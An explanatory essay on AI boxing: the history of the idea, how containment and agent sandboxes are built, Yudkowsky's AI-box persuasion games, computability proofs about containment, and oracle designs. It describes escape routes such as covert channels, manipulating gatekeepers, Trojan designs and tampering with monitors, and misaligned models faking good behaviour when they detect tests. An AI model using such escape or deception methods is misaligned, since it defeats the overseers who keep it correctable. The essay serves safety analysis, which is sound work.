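# Is boxing an AI a sound safety strategy, or should a system too risky to release not be built?

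## What boxing an AI means and what it is for

AI boxing, or containment, means running an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through a few restricted, monitored channels. A channel is any path by which information or effects pass between the system and the world, whether or not the builders intended it. One example of a box is a computer in a locked room on which a model can only print text to a screen. Another is a software enclosure in which a model can write and run programs but cannot reach the internet.

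People propose boxes for AI systems they do not yet trust. Much of the writing on the subject concerns superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task, but the same techniques apply to existing systems. If a system might do great harm when unconfined, a box seems to let its builders study it, and perhaps profit from it, at much lower risk. People disagree about whether boxes do this, and whether anyone should build a system that needs one so badly.

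### Where the idea comes from

The problem of confining a program is older than any AI that would need confining. Yampolskiy recounts in *The AI containment problem* that in 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to run a program so that it could pass information only to the party that called it. Lampson had ordinary software in mind, such as a commercial service handling a customer's private data.

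The idea of boxing an AI developed on SL4, a mailing list about the prospect of superhuman AI. In June 2001 its members were arguing about an "AI jail" and how the jailers would know when to open it. A year later Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described the proposal in the form people still debate. The AI would sit in sealed hardware with one communications channel to its original programmers, and stay there until they were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, rejected this plan and offered to play the AI in a role-playing test against anyone who supported boxing. The other player was the gatekeeper, a person who talks to a boxed system and can let it out.

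Academic papers followed about a decade later. Roman Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) proposed a confinement protocol to address a problem the philosopher David Chalmers had posed. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) examined the oracle, an AI used only to answer questions. James Babcock, Janos Kramar and Yampolskiy then brought the subject closer to practical computer security in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017).

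### The parts of a box

Suppose a company has trained a language model and wants to study it before anyone relies on it. Engineers copy the model onto one computer in a locked room and remove the network hardware. The computer now has an air gap, which means it is physically cut off from outside networks. Researchers type questions, and the answers appear as text on a screen. A separate device records every exchange. Two or three people read the answers, and one of them, the gatekeeper, has the authority to connect the computer to a network or copy the model elsewhere.

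Builders can make each part stricter. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) describes a box inside a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), buried in a concrete bunker. The AI controls no moving parts, and a gatekeeper can set off explosives placed around the box. Armstrong prefers crude barriers to sophisticated ones because an AI might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock, but it cannot break through a wall if it has no limbs.

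The keepers can also restrict the output. If the system may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each reply carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, while a page of English carries perhaps a few thousand. That leaves much less room for persuasion in any one answer, though the information adds up over many questions. Wiping the system's memory after each run hinders plans that need several conversations. Armstrong expects restricting the input to help less, because a very capable system could infer a great deal from its keepers' questions, and they would have no good way of knowing how much.

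A boxed AI may also have channels that nobody designed. Yampolskiy, following Lampson, separates legitimate channels, such as the text terminal, from covert ones, such as an AI using its processor's cooling fan to send signals in Morse code. The people around the machine are channels too. If a researcher copies a program off the screen and runs it on an office laptop, the model has affected the outside world even though the air gap is intact. The person doesn't have to be the gatekeeper. The rules for Yudkowsky's game exclude, as a separate problem, an AI that escapes by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone. An air gap also doesn't protect what is inside the room. Babcock and colleagues pointed out that a system might still tamper with the tests, the monitors or the hardware.

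A keyboard and a screen are too little for studying an agent, a model that carries out tasks of many steps using software tools. For agents the usual box is a sandbox: a software environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. The word has drifted. In computer security it refers to restrictions on what an untrusted program may do and touch, but AI researchers also apply it to simulators and supervised trials, as Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) observe in *AI Sandboxes*, and some of those hold nothing in. Their own, broader definition is useful mainly as a checklist. They write a sandbox as

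S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

and the locked room has all eight parts. U is the system under test, here the model, and E is the environment it meets, here one bare computer. B is the boundary: the room and the air gap. C stands for the inputs that the experimenters control (the questions), M for the monitors (the recorder), I for the means of intervening (the power switch) and A for the evidence that survives afterwards (the transcripts). R is the residual risk, meaning whatever might get out anyway, such as a message in the fan noise or a reader who changes sides.

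*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a current design for testing agents in which the agent works in a sandbox inside an outer boundary that separate controls enforce. Between the two are the monitors, the records and, in some tests, a simulated outside system, such as a dummy of another organisation's server, so that evaluators can watch what an agent does after it breaks out of the sandbox. Some of the controls are simple rules, like a block on all connections to the public internet. Others are supervisors, human or AI, who judge a proposed action before it goes ahead. The shutdown controls need a record of everything the agent set in motion, because it may have delegated work to other agents, scheduled tasks for later, or even left a program that starts when the agent's regular signal stops.

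### Misalignment, and why good behaviour may not reveal it

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its builders did not intend and would reject. This can happen unintentionally because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing goals into them line by line. Much of the later training consists of having the system attempt many tasks, scoring the results and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. More than one goal can produce high scores. For example, a model that has learned to write code that passes tests might be aiming to write correct code, or to pass the tests by any available means. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that the way developers now train agents can leave them with goals nobody gave them, and that such agents may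 break safety rules they understand and hide that they did so. The panel, 40 experts set up as a group by the UN General Assembly, was reporting on a real incident in which one company's agents breached another company's systems.

A system's good behaviour may not show which goal it has. An aligned model in a box gives helpful answers because it aims to help. A misaligned model might give the same answers to stop researchers from retraining it, deleting it or keeping it boxed. To do this, it has to recognise that it is or may be in a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Lu argues that tests should be designed with this in mind. Because a capable agent may notice the monitoring and change its behaviour or hide what it can do, the monitor should send its findings out by a one-way route and never back to the agent.

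A pass can then be weak evidence of alignment, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the researchers start with a 50% chance that the model is misaligned. An aligned model would pass their test 99 times in 100, and a misaligned model that recognises the test and its stakes would pass 95 times in 100. A pass raises their confidence that the model is aligned from 50% to only about 51%. A failure is much stronger evidence, and raises the chance of misalignment to about 83%. If the misaligned model could not recognise the test and passed only half the time, a pass would raise confidence in alignment to about 66%. The value of the test therefore depends on how a misaligned model would behave in it, which the researchers may be unable to measure.

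Armstrong suggests a partial remedy in which researchers ask only questions they could answer themselves, given time, and pick at random which answers to check after the system has responded. The system then cannot limit its honesty to the answers that will be checked. This gives researchers a fair estimate of how reliable its answers are on that kind of question. They cannot use the method on questions that no human can check, or to learn what the system would do with powers it lacks inside the box.

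### Training, running, using, releasing

Arguments about whether to "build" or "deploy" a dangerous system often run together four acts that a company can take separately.

Training produces the system. Running it under restriction, as in the locked room, lets people study it or ask it questions. In internal use, the builder's staff have the unreleased system write the company's software or carry out research, often with access to internal files and accounts. Release makes the system available to people outside the organisation that built it.

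These acts need not happen in order, and a box can surround more than one of them. A model that learns by attempting tasks is already running while it trains, so training may need its own containment. But some of the 2002 proposals Yudkowsky mentioned were to train an AI with exposure to the outside world and box it afterwards. Others were to use a larger box consisting of a whole sealed laboratory.

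A model can be unreleased without being boxed, a distinction that is easily lost. It may be working all day on its builder's network, with many channels to the outside world, most of them unmonitored. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, objects on these grounds to safety rules built around a test before release. Such rules suit products that become dangerous only once customers have them. Before a powerful model is released, thieves can steal it from the company's servers and employees can misuse it for their own ends. Even running a model only to test it carries some risk, and Lu notes that the harm can fall on organisations that neither trained, tested nor hosted it.

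### Three jobs for a box

What a box has to achieve depends on what its builders believe about the system inside.

Developers may believe that an AI is unsafe and plan to confine it permanently, making what use they can of its answers. The box then has to hold for as long as the AI runs, on the presumption that the AI wants to escape, and one complete failure may be irreversible.

Developers may also box a system because they don't know whether it is safe and want to find out. A box for testing has to hold only as long as the tests last, but unlike a box meant only for confinement, it must also let researchers learn something. These two requirements conflict. Lu explains that evaluators may deliberately relax some safeguards inside the sandbox to see behaviour those safeguards would normally block, and may let a failure continue to observe what follows, provided the outer boundary holds.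 Babcock and colleagues had testing in mind when they called containment "not a long-term solution" and valued it as a tool for developing systems that would not need it.

The third possibility is that the builders believe the system is safe and want protection in case they are wrong. The box is then one of several layers of protection, so that one failure is not enough for disaster. Engineers call this defence in depth. The other layers might include auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards, all of which the UK's AI Security Institute lists in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026). An extra layer can be worth having even if it would stop only some of the systems that might go wrong. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, describes boxing as a low-quality solution by itself that could still stop some treacherous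 AIs when added to other measures.

Many disagreements about boxing arise because people have different purposes in mind. The reference page on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of this debate, says that anyone is unlikely to be able to box a human-level AI in the long term, but that boxing may add some safety while people develop a better AI. Both claims can be true because the first is about long-term confinement and the second is about a more modest goal. Yampolskiy also doubts that long-term confinement is possible, but he hopes a good protocol would give researchers "a little more time", so he sees value in confinement even if it eventually fails. People who have the same purpose in mind still disagree about how capable the boxed AI will be and what its builders would do without a box.

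There are three positions on these questions. The first is that no box can contain a system smarter than its keepers, because the system will find a flaw in the box or in the people guarding it. The second, the do-not-build argument, is that developers should not create a system unless they are confident enough to let it out. The third is that containment is worth developing despite its limits, as a place to test systems, an extra layer of protection and a way to gain time.

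## The argument that no box can hold an AI smarter than its keepers

People who hold this view argue that the keepers have to block every route by which the AI could affect the outside world, while the AI needs only one route that they missed. The keepers look for weaknesses themselves or hire other people to look, so they block only the routes that humans have thought of. A superintelligence would search faster and know more, so it could probably find and use a route that the keepers hadn't blocked.

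Asking for an example of an escape route doesn't refute the argument, because it concerns routes that neither the keepers nor their critics can describe. The keepers could block any route a critic described. This makes the argument hard to answer, but also hard to test. A box that has held for a year may be secure, or the AI may not have found a way out yet, or it may be waiting to use one.

Yudkowsky argues mainly that the keepers are the weak point. However good the hardware is, somebody has to read the output, and as he puts it, "Humans are not secure." He thinks a mind that is both faster and better than a human one could probably take control of a person through a text terminal. People who say they would refuse mean that they can't think of an argument that would move them, which is weak evidence about what a much better thinker could come up with.

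Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, summarised a study in which language models were more persuasive than humans in some circumstances, including when they were misleading people. The participants became less persuaded as the experiment went on, perhaps because they grew used to the model's style. This evidence falls well short of showing that a superintelligence could persuade its keepers to release it, since the participants were not guarding anything and none of the models was superintelligent.

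In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) made the broader claim that no method, boxing included, can fully control advanced AI. He quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two meanings of "impossible": a mathematical proof from stated assumptions, and "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy wants to establish the first. Yudkowsky said he had only ever meant the second, and he warned against writing off the whole problem of building safe AI before studying it closely.

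He points out that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they put resources into it, but he finds no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that anyone could control a superintelligence. He argues that we should plan for the worst case, an AI that repeatedly improves itself, because technology will eventually produce one and we will get only one attempt to control it. He doesn't accept partial safety as safety when extinction is possible. He reports that other researchers generally share his doubts about keeping an AI in a box for the long term.

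The first step in this argument is the weakest. The lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it is impossible, and engineers build most things without either proof. The worst-case standard also narrows the conclusion. It gives builders a reason not to rely on a box for a self-improving superintelligence, but little guidance about a system that is somewhat better than its keepers at some tasks and worse at others. The claim that boxes are temporary is easier to defend. A box with a 1% chance of failing in any given week has about a 41% chance of failing within a year if the weeks are independent, and a higher chance if the AI improves in the meantime.

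Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee a win, however. A competent child can hold a superintelligence to a draw at noughts and crosses, because the game has so few possible moves that the child can learn to cover them all. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether a box can be simple enough for its keepers to cover every escape route, or whether any real arrangement of hardware, software and people has too many.

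### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky's role-playing test was for people who thought an AI could not persuade them to release it. In his account, the person playing the AI believes that a superhuman mind can take over a human one through a text-only terminal, while the gatekeeper has firmly decided against release and can't imagine how even such a mind would persuade them. No human can demonstrate the AI player's claim directly, but if a human playing the AI could persuade a confident gatekeeper, a superintelligence presumably could too.

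Under Yudkowsky's rules, the players talk by private text chat for at least two hours. The AI player may say anything, true or false, but may not offer the gatekeeper money or any other inducement from outside the game. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" doesn't count, and neither does passing out a blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to escape.

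The gatekeeper must stay engaged until the time is up but can otherwise resist by any means, including using bad logic, stepping out of character and refusing every argument. The AI player controls much of the imagined world. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply "here it is", and both players then treat the cure as real. The AI player also supplies the results of any test of the cure or inspection of the AI's code. A single gatekeeper has the power and authority to open the box, and may not consult friends or make the AI convince a committee. Afterwards, the players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to reveal more.

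Yudkowsky wrote these rules after the first two tests. For those tests, the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum, though he says he kept to the AI player's rules both times. In March 2002 he played against Nathan Russell and offered him $10 for keeping the AI in. In July he played against David McFadzean and offered $20. Both gatekeepers let the AI out. They gave up the prize by doing so but lost nothing else.

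People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article hostile to Yudkowsky, puts the top stake at $5,000. He played three of these games after checking that the gatekeepers could afford to lose the money. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. Russell Wallace, one of the winning gatekeepers, said he had treated release as a serious question but was at no point "on the verge of doing it."

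Other people have also played the AI. Justin Corwin ran 26 games. According to LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing*, he set no time limit and approached the gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. The wiki combines the two men's results, saying they got out on "many - but not all - occasions". Tuxedage, a member of LessWrong, lost one game, described two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and at the end of 2013 reported three wins and three losses. Tuxedage advised other AI players to forget about a universal trick, find out what moves the particular opponent, and work on the emotions. In a later game, the subject of *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the players again kept the conversation secret. In response, one reader offered to bet at least $10,000, at odds of ten to one, on keeping any AI player in the box.

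These games do count against the belief that people who are confident they would refuse to release an AI are secure gatekeepers. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, and at least some of them let the AI out within hours, even though their opponent was human. The later losses don't change this, because a single release is enough to show that such confidence can be mistaken. The AI player also has handicaps that a real superintelligence wouldn't have, such as a short session, ordinary human ability and a ban on escaping by trickery.

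The AI-box games don't show how often a real gatekeeper would give in. The players were volunteers from a small community, and the wiki article objects that Yudkowsky won against sympathisers and lost to outsiders. Yudkowsky's two losses in high-stakes games suggest that motive matters. The gatekeeper who lost the first high-stakes game has said he tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see the methods, and that he doubts Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win. He still supports boxing. A real gatekeeper would have much stronger reasons to refuse than any player, but also stronger reasons to agree, since a real AI might be able to cure diseases.

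The secrecy rule is the biggest obstacle to learning more. Yudkowsky adopted it because he thought readers of a transcript would tell themselves they wouldn't have fallen for that particular argument. But without transcripts, nobody can tell whether the winning argument was one a real AI could use. The wiki article lists the tactic of telling the gatekeeper that a win for the AI would draw public attention to the dangers of AI, which many of these gatekeepers would have welcomed. A real AI could not use this tactic. It arguably breaks the rule against outside inducements, but outsiders can't check whether anyone tried it.

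The test also gave a single gatekeeper sole power to release the AI. Some people were proposing that arrangement in 2002, so it was a fair target, but a security engineer would be unlikely to choose it. Yudkowsky suggested variants that would test better designs. In one, the AI has to persuade most of a committee. In another, several gatekeepers can each physically open the box but are allowed to do so only together, and the AI can speak to each of them in secret. A third would also let the AI win by getting a Trojan horse past the gatekeeper, with an outside judge deciding whether it had. He left these for others to run and described the results of the original test as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

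### A proof from computability theory

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) offered a proof closer to what Yampolskiy wanted. It uses computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot calculate, and rests on Alan Turing's 1930s work on the halting problem.

Some programs finish and others run forever. Turing proved that no procedure can take any program and any input and always determine correctly, in finite time, which will happen. If such a procedure existed, somebody could write a contrary program that takes the code of any program and applies the procedure to find out whether that program would halt when given its own code. The contrary program then loops forever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When the contrary program is given its own code, whichever answer the procedure returns is wrong,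 so the procedure cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues carry this result over to harm as follows.

1. Suppose there is a function Harm(R, D) that takes any program R and any input D and always returns, in finite time, TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it would not. A second function, Control(R, D), could then block R whenever Harm returned TRUE and let it run otherwise.
2. Choose any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), with two instructions. The first is to run T on I. The second is to run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time to do it.
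3. T runs in isolation, so the first instruction hurts nobody. The program reaches the second instruction only if T halts. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if T halts on I, and otherwise does not.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm with the input (T, I). The result is TRUE if T halts and FALSE if T runs forever.
5. Harm has now solved the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so the function Harm cannot exist.

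For example, suppose T checks the even numbers above 2 in order and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. T halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, an 18th-century claim that no such number exists, is false. A perfect harm checker would have to settle that conjecture to decide whether one short program was dangerous, and to settle every other problem that somebody could encode this way.

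To extend the argument to superintelligence, the authors assume that the AI's program can simulate any other program, that its input can be as complicated as the state of the world, and that it can take some harmful action. Judging such a machine is then as hard as judging every program at once, so they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

The proof is valid, but the word "contained" in the title has an unusual meaning. A machine counts as containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A sealed bunker that blocks everything doesn't qualify, because it also blocks harmless actions. The thought experiment in the 2021 version assumes a perfect box, in which experts test the AI before deciding whether to let it out. The question is whether they could guarantee a correct verdict. The theorem therefore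 bears on the decision to open the box, not on whether the box would leak.

For the same reason, the proof does not rule out physical isolation. Suppose the only way to harm anyone was to press a particular red button. No general procedure could work out which of all possible programs would eventually press it, but engineers could still build a machine with no connection to the button, or one that cuts its own power on getting near it. In practice, there are a great many ways to cause harm, and the AI's keepers can carry out most of them. That is a serious problem, but it does not follow from the proof.

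A time limit also makes the question decidable. No general method can determine whether any given program will ever take a certain step, but one can find out whether it will do so within its first million steps by running it in isolation for that long. Turing's undecidability result therefore doesn't rule out a time-limited trial of an AI. The trial would still have to reproduce whatever the AI would meet outside, including people's reactions, and that may be far beyond anyone's ability.

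*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 draft by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, said that containment was impossible in principle. The published 2021 version is more cautious. It refers to "total containment" and adds that practical methods can use approximate answers, leaving "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in the best case. Keepers would welcome an error rate of one in a billion. Nobody has shown how to achieve that for harm by a superintelligence, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

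Press coverage took the result to mean that complex AI can't be made safe, which prompted a reply from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The Centre's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues mainly that keepers need to judge only the particular program in front of them, not every possible program. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers have proved that particular pieces of software, including an operating system, do what they should.

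Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that such proofs exist for restricted kinds of program, such as those for scheduling trains, but they think a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. CSER answers that those problems aren't arbitrary either, so builders could in principle design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues also quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with pencil and paper is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that although people could carry out any program, they act for reasons, and we don't call them unpredictable in principle.

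CSER is right about the logic. The proof shows that no checker can work for every AI, but it leaves open whether anyone can check a particular one. That may still be too hard in practice, and CSER concedes that AI programs can be complex enough to have consequences nobody foresaw. The authors' own example is the "busy beaver", the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. When they wrote, mathematicians had not settled the case of machines with only five internal states, with about 40 machines unresolved. An online collaboration settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. So people can sometimes answer individual cases of an undecidable problem, but even tiny programs can take decades, and a modern AI system is far larger.

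Keepers can also reject whatever they can't verify. The proof assumes a checker that is always right and always answers yes or no. A commenter on *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* describes a weaker one, whose two answers are "I can confirm this is secure" and, in effect, "I can't confirm it, so fix it". It doesn't have to solve the halting problem, because it can reject any program it can't handle. Programmers already use tools like this. A comment on *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* explains that the languages Coq and Idris accept a program only if they can establish that it halts. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment: Machines that Halt* (2024) applies a similar idea to AI. It accepts the impossibility results and then constructs a set of machines that avoids them.

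A cautious checker rejects safe programs along with dangerous ones. One that rejected everything would never approve a dangerous program, but it would be useless. Whether a checker could ever approve a superintelligence worth having is an open engineering problem, which the commenter who describes the idea calls fiendishly difficult. Since the theorem doesn't settle the matter, the claim that no box can hold a superintelligence has to rest on the earlier argument about escape routes that the keepers missed.

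### Prisoners, guards and chess engines

Humans confine able and motivated adversaries all the time. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on a role-playing game's forum, a user called Arenamontanus replied to Byzantine Laser by passing on a colleague's counterexample of real prisoners. Presumably many prisoners argue for their release, but very few get out that way. The guard who hears the argument can't act on it alone, because prisons divide authority among people who check each other's decisions. Prisons also punish disloyal staff. A prisoner who persuades one guard still has to get past another at the front gate, who may never have spoken to the prisoner and has no wish to help.

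Builders could organise a box the same way. The people who talk to the AI would be unable to connect it to anything, just as a prison psychologist doesn't carry the keys, and the people who could connect it would never talk to it. This would avoid the problem in Yudkowsky's game, where the same person talks to the AI and decides whether to release it. It would help less if a keeper ran the AI's program on an outside computer or followed advice that looked harmless, because nobody would then have to decide to release the AI.

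A group of keepers also gives the AI more people to manipulate. It could tell each keeper that the others were about to give in, or offer one of them a private deal. The comparison with prisons overstates the keepers' chances, because guards and prisoners are both human. Guards know roughly what a prisoner can do because they have seen thousands, and prisons have improved their methods after escapes that did limited damage. Keepers of a superintelligence would have no such record to learn from. Arenamontanus compared planning against the tactics humans have used in the box game to chimpanzees building a trap that no chimpanzee could escape, then putting a human in it.

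Chess offers a better way to think about a gap in ability. A strong program such as Stockfish will beat an amateur a hundred times in a row even if it starts without its queen. If it also starts without both rooks, the amateur may usually win. The program has then given up 19 of its 39 points of material, by the standard count of nine for a queen and five for a rook. It still calculates much further ahead than its opponent, but it has too few pieces left to use that advantage.

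The equivalent for a boxed AI is to take away network access, memory between sessions, computing time and most of its output. Some handicap must be large enough to contain it. An AI stored on a disk that nobody ever runs can't escape, and even a very intelligent AI can't make a one-letter message very persuasive. Taken literally, the claim that no box can hold a superintelligence is therefore false. Its defenders need the narrower claim that no box can hold one while the keepers get enough out of it to justify building it.

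Even the narrower claim doesn't follow from superior intelligence alone, since skill can't make up for every lack of means. But keepers would find it hard to know how large a handicap they need. Chess players learned what a queen is worth by playing many games, and losing one did little harm. Keepers could calibrate a box that way on weaker systems, some of which broke out of their sandboxes in 2026, but not on a superintelligence, because its first escape might be irreversible. A chess handicap also stays fixed during the game, while an AI could reduce its handicap by persuading a keeper to copy out a single file. And a handicap that contains this year's system may be too small for the next one.

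## The conflict between keeping an AI confined and using its answers

Enough restrictions would contain any AI, but people build one to get something from it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to work on superintelligence, describe this conflict in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. If developers buried an AI's computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never let anyone near them, the AI would be safe but useless, since it couldn't cure a disease or invent anything. If they open a channel to benefit from its work, the AI can use the same channel for its own purposes.

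Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice. The developers hope that through her it will produce technology no human could have invented. Suppose it gives her the plans for a machine. Alice orders the parts, assembles them in the stated order and switches the machine on, without fully understanding what most of the steps are for. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Alice is now serving as the AI's arms and legs.

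This argument applies even if Alice is incorruptible. She could refuse every request to connect the AI to a network and still build whatever it designs, because that is her job. Readers often confuse this with the argument that a clever AI could persuade its gatekeeper to release it.

The weakest step in the dilemma is the inference that Alice cannot check what she could not have invented. People can often recognise a good answer that they would never have found. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that checking a superintelligence's invention would be like trying to understand a machine built by aliens with a strong incentive to trick you. That seems right for a machine, but much less so for a crossword solution, which people can check against the clues.

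### An AI that never asks to leave

Carl Feynman described another way out in June 2001, in the SL4 discussion about an AI jail. Another member, Jimmy Wales, had imagined visiting the AI for 30 minutes with a gun and no key to the box. Feynman agreed that keeping an AI confined forever would be easy, but asked when its keepers would let it out.

In Feynman's story, five people visit the AI in turn. The first leaves with stock tips that make him a billionaire, and the second with advice that saves her marriage. The third leaves with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The fourth leaves with spiritual insights that bring peace of mind to thousands of followers, and the fifth with the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The AI is always nice and never asks for its freedom.

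When the visitors come back, the billionaire offers five billion dollars if the keepers let the AI run a mutual fund, and the wife wants it to counsel other couples by telephone. The mathematician wants to correspond with it. The guru's followers hold a vigil on the keepers' lawn, and the pharmacologist wants the AI to have a brain scanner, a chemistry lab and some patients. Even if the keepers refuse, their board of directors or the government may agree, and a system administrator may already have left with a backup tape. Once free, the AI soon controls billions of dollars and has the trust of thousands of people. If it then stops being nice, nobody can do anything about it.

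Feynman thought an AI might well be able to control people's minds, but left this out of the story because others disagreed, and the story works without it. The story also doesn't require the AI to lie, since a patient hostile AI could give the same five gifts as a friendly one.

Keepers would have more choices than they do in the story, though. The mathematician only wants more letters, while the billionaire wants the AI to control money and the pharmacologist wants it to have a laboratory. Keepers could agree to the first request and refuse the other two. A company could also sell a boxed AI's answers for years, which would give its board a financial reason to keep the box shut. Still, every good answer adds to the pressure to open the box, and nobody has seen the danger that is the reason for keeping it shut.

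There is some evidence that an AI can win allies without trying. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a 2022 post proposing a procedure for boxed training, cites the case of Google engineer Blake Lemoine. While testing the company's LaMDA chatbot, Lemoine came to believe it was "a sweet kid", published confidential information about it and invited a lawyer to represent it. LaMDA almost certainly did not plan this. But the case involves only one sympathiser, and Google fired him and did not free the chatbot.

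Commercial demand has been more effective at getting AI out of the box. Yudkowsky and Soares now call the idea of a lab keeping advanced AI in a box "rather quaint", because companies connect their models to the internet, and to customers' email and calendars, as fast as they can. They do this because a model with more access makes more money.

Reliance on a boxed AI's answers could also make confinement ineffective, even if the AI never escapes. Armstrong warns in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that a boxed AI might become so important to the economy that people wouldn't dare turn it off, whatever it did. Its keepers would then have lost their main means of stopping it.

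### How much an answer can carry

People usually try to get both safety and usefulness by building an oracle, a confined AI that only answers questions. Armstrong argues that a safe oracle must be easier to build than a safe AI that acts on its own, because people with different values can agree on what it should do. Libertarians and communists, for example, would want an independent AI to have very different values, but they would agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. He still thinks an oracle that only talks could be dangerous, since it could describe a brilliant technology that contains an undetectable "poison pill".

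Limiting the length of the answers makes this harder. A message of *b* bits is one of 2^*b* possible messages. A yes-or-no answer is 1 bit. A probability to three decimal places has about a thousand possible values, so it carries about 10 bits. A page of English carries about 2,000 bits, very roughly 1 for each character, so the number of possible messages is about 1 followed by 602 zeros. An AI limited to yes-or-no answers would have to be asked 2,000 questions to send as much, and its keepers would choose the questions.

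Suppose doctors list 1,024 drugs already in use and ask an oracle which to test against a disease that none of them is known to treat. The answer is 10 bits, and if the oracle is honest, it could save years of work. Whatever the oracle picks, the doctors know how to give the drug and what its side effects are, and they would run a trial before relying on it. A hostile oracle could waste the trial by naming a useless drug, or pick the one most likely to hurt these particular patients. But it could not add anything to the list, and the doctors would understand every instruction they carried out.

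But a short answer isn't always safe. Chemists commonly put the number of possible drug-sized molecules at around 10^60, so an oracle could specify one that nobody has ever examined in about 200 bits, a tenth of a page, and people might then take it. Even a single bit can do great harm if the question is whether a vaccine is safe for everyone. Armstrong concedes that an oracle with limited output could still steer human development through the content of its answers. The danger depends on what people do with the answer they get, which a limit on the number of possible answers doesn't control.

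*How Do We Align an AGI* tries to reconcile confining an AI with using its answers by weighing what researchers can expect to learn from each bit of output against the risk that the AI uses that bit to manipulate them. Researchers should open a channel only if the expected benefit outweighs the risk, and should start with the tests from which they learn the most per bit. An automated test that produces a single percentage would come before any test in which people read the AI's writing. For a sufficiently capable model, adding another safety researcher or another tool for inspecting the model's internal workings could make things worse, because each gives the AI another way to reach a person.

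The post also concedes that raw bits may be the wrong unit, since the same message is less dangerous to people who have plenty of time to think it over. It suggests that an oracle limited to multiple-choice answers, with many experts patiently auditing each one, could be informative and secure against even the most intelligent AI. Even if that is right, somebody would have to estimate how dangerous each bit is from a system whose abilities nobody has measured, which the post admits would be difficult.

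Another of Armstrong's safeguards is to put the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would then succeed only if they all told the same one. This could work well for questions with many possible answers, provided the oracles really are different. Models trained on much the same text might arrive at the same lie independently. The method also works poorly for short answers. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so two oracles that both lied would agree.

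### Answers that need no trust

The best response to the dilemma is to ask an oracle for answers that people can check without trusting it. For example, finding two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but if the oracle gives 89 and 97, anyone can multiply them in a minute. This check works even if the oracle is hostile or broken, though a dishonest oracle can still refuse to answer.

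Testing can't fully establish that a drug designed by a confined AI is safe. Showing that the drug cures a disease doesn't show that it does nothing else. A trial might follow a few thousand people for a few years, so it could miss an effect that takes twenty years to appear or occurs only in combination with another substance. Regulators accept this risk for ordinary drugs because the chemists who design them aren't trying to get a harmful drug through the trial. A misaligned AI might be, and it could choose a molecule because its harm would appear only after the trial had ended.

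Software falls in between. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion of them a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. An AI could write a program that works correctly on every input but one, and testers would almost certainly never find the exception. They can do better by asking for a proof that the program meets a precise specification, as engineers have done for some software written by people. The difficulty is then in writing the specification, which has to cover everything the program must not do. That is manageable for a sorting routine, but nobody knows how to do it for a program that runs a hospital.

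A correct answer can still be harmful. A method for breaking the encryption that protects banks or a recipe for a poison could pass every test of correctness. Checking protects people from false answers, but they still have to decide which true answers they want.

### The mathematics of 2026

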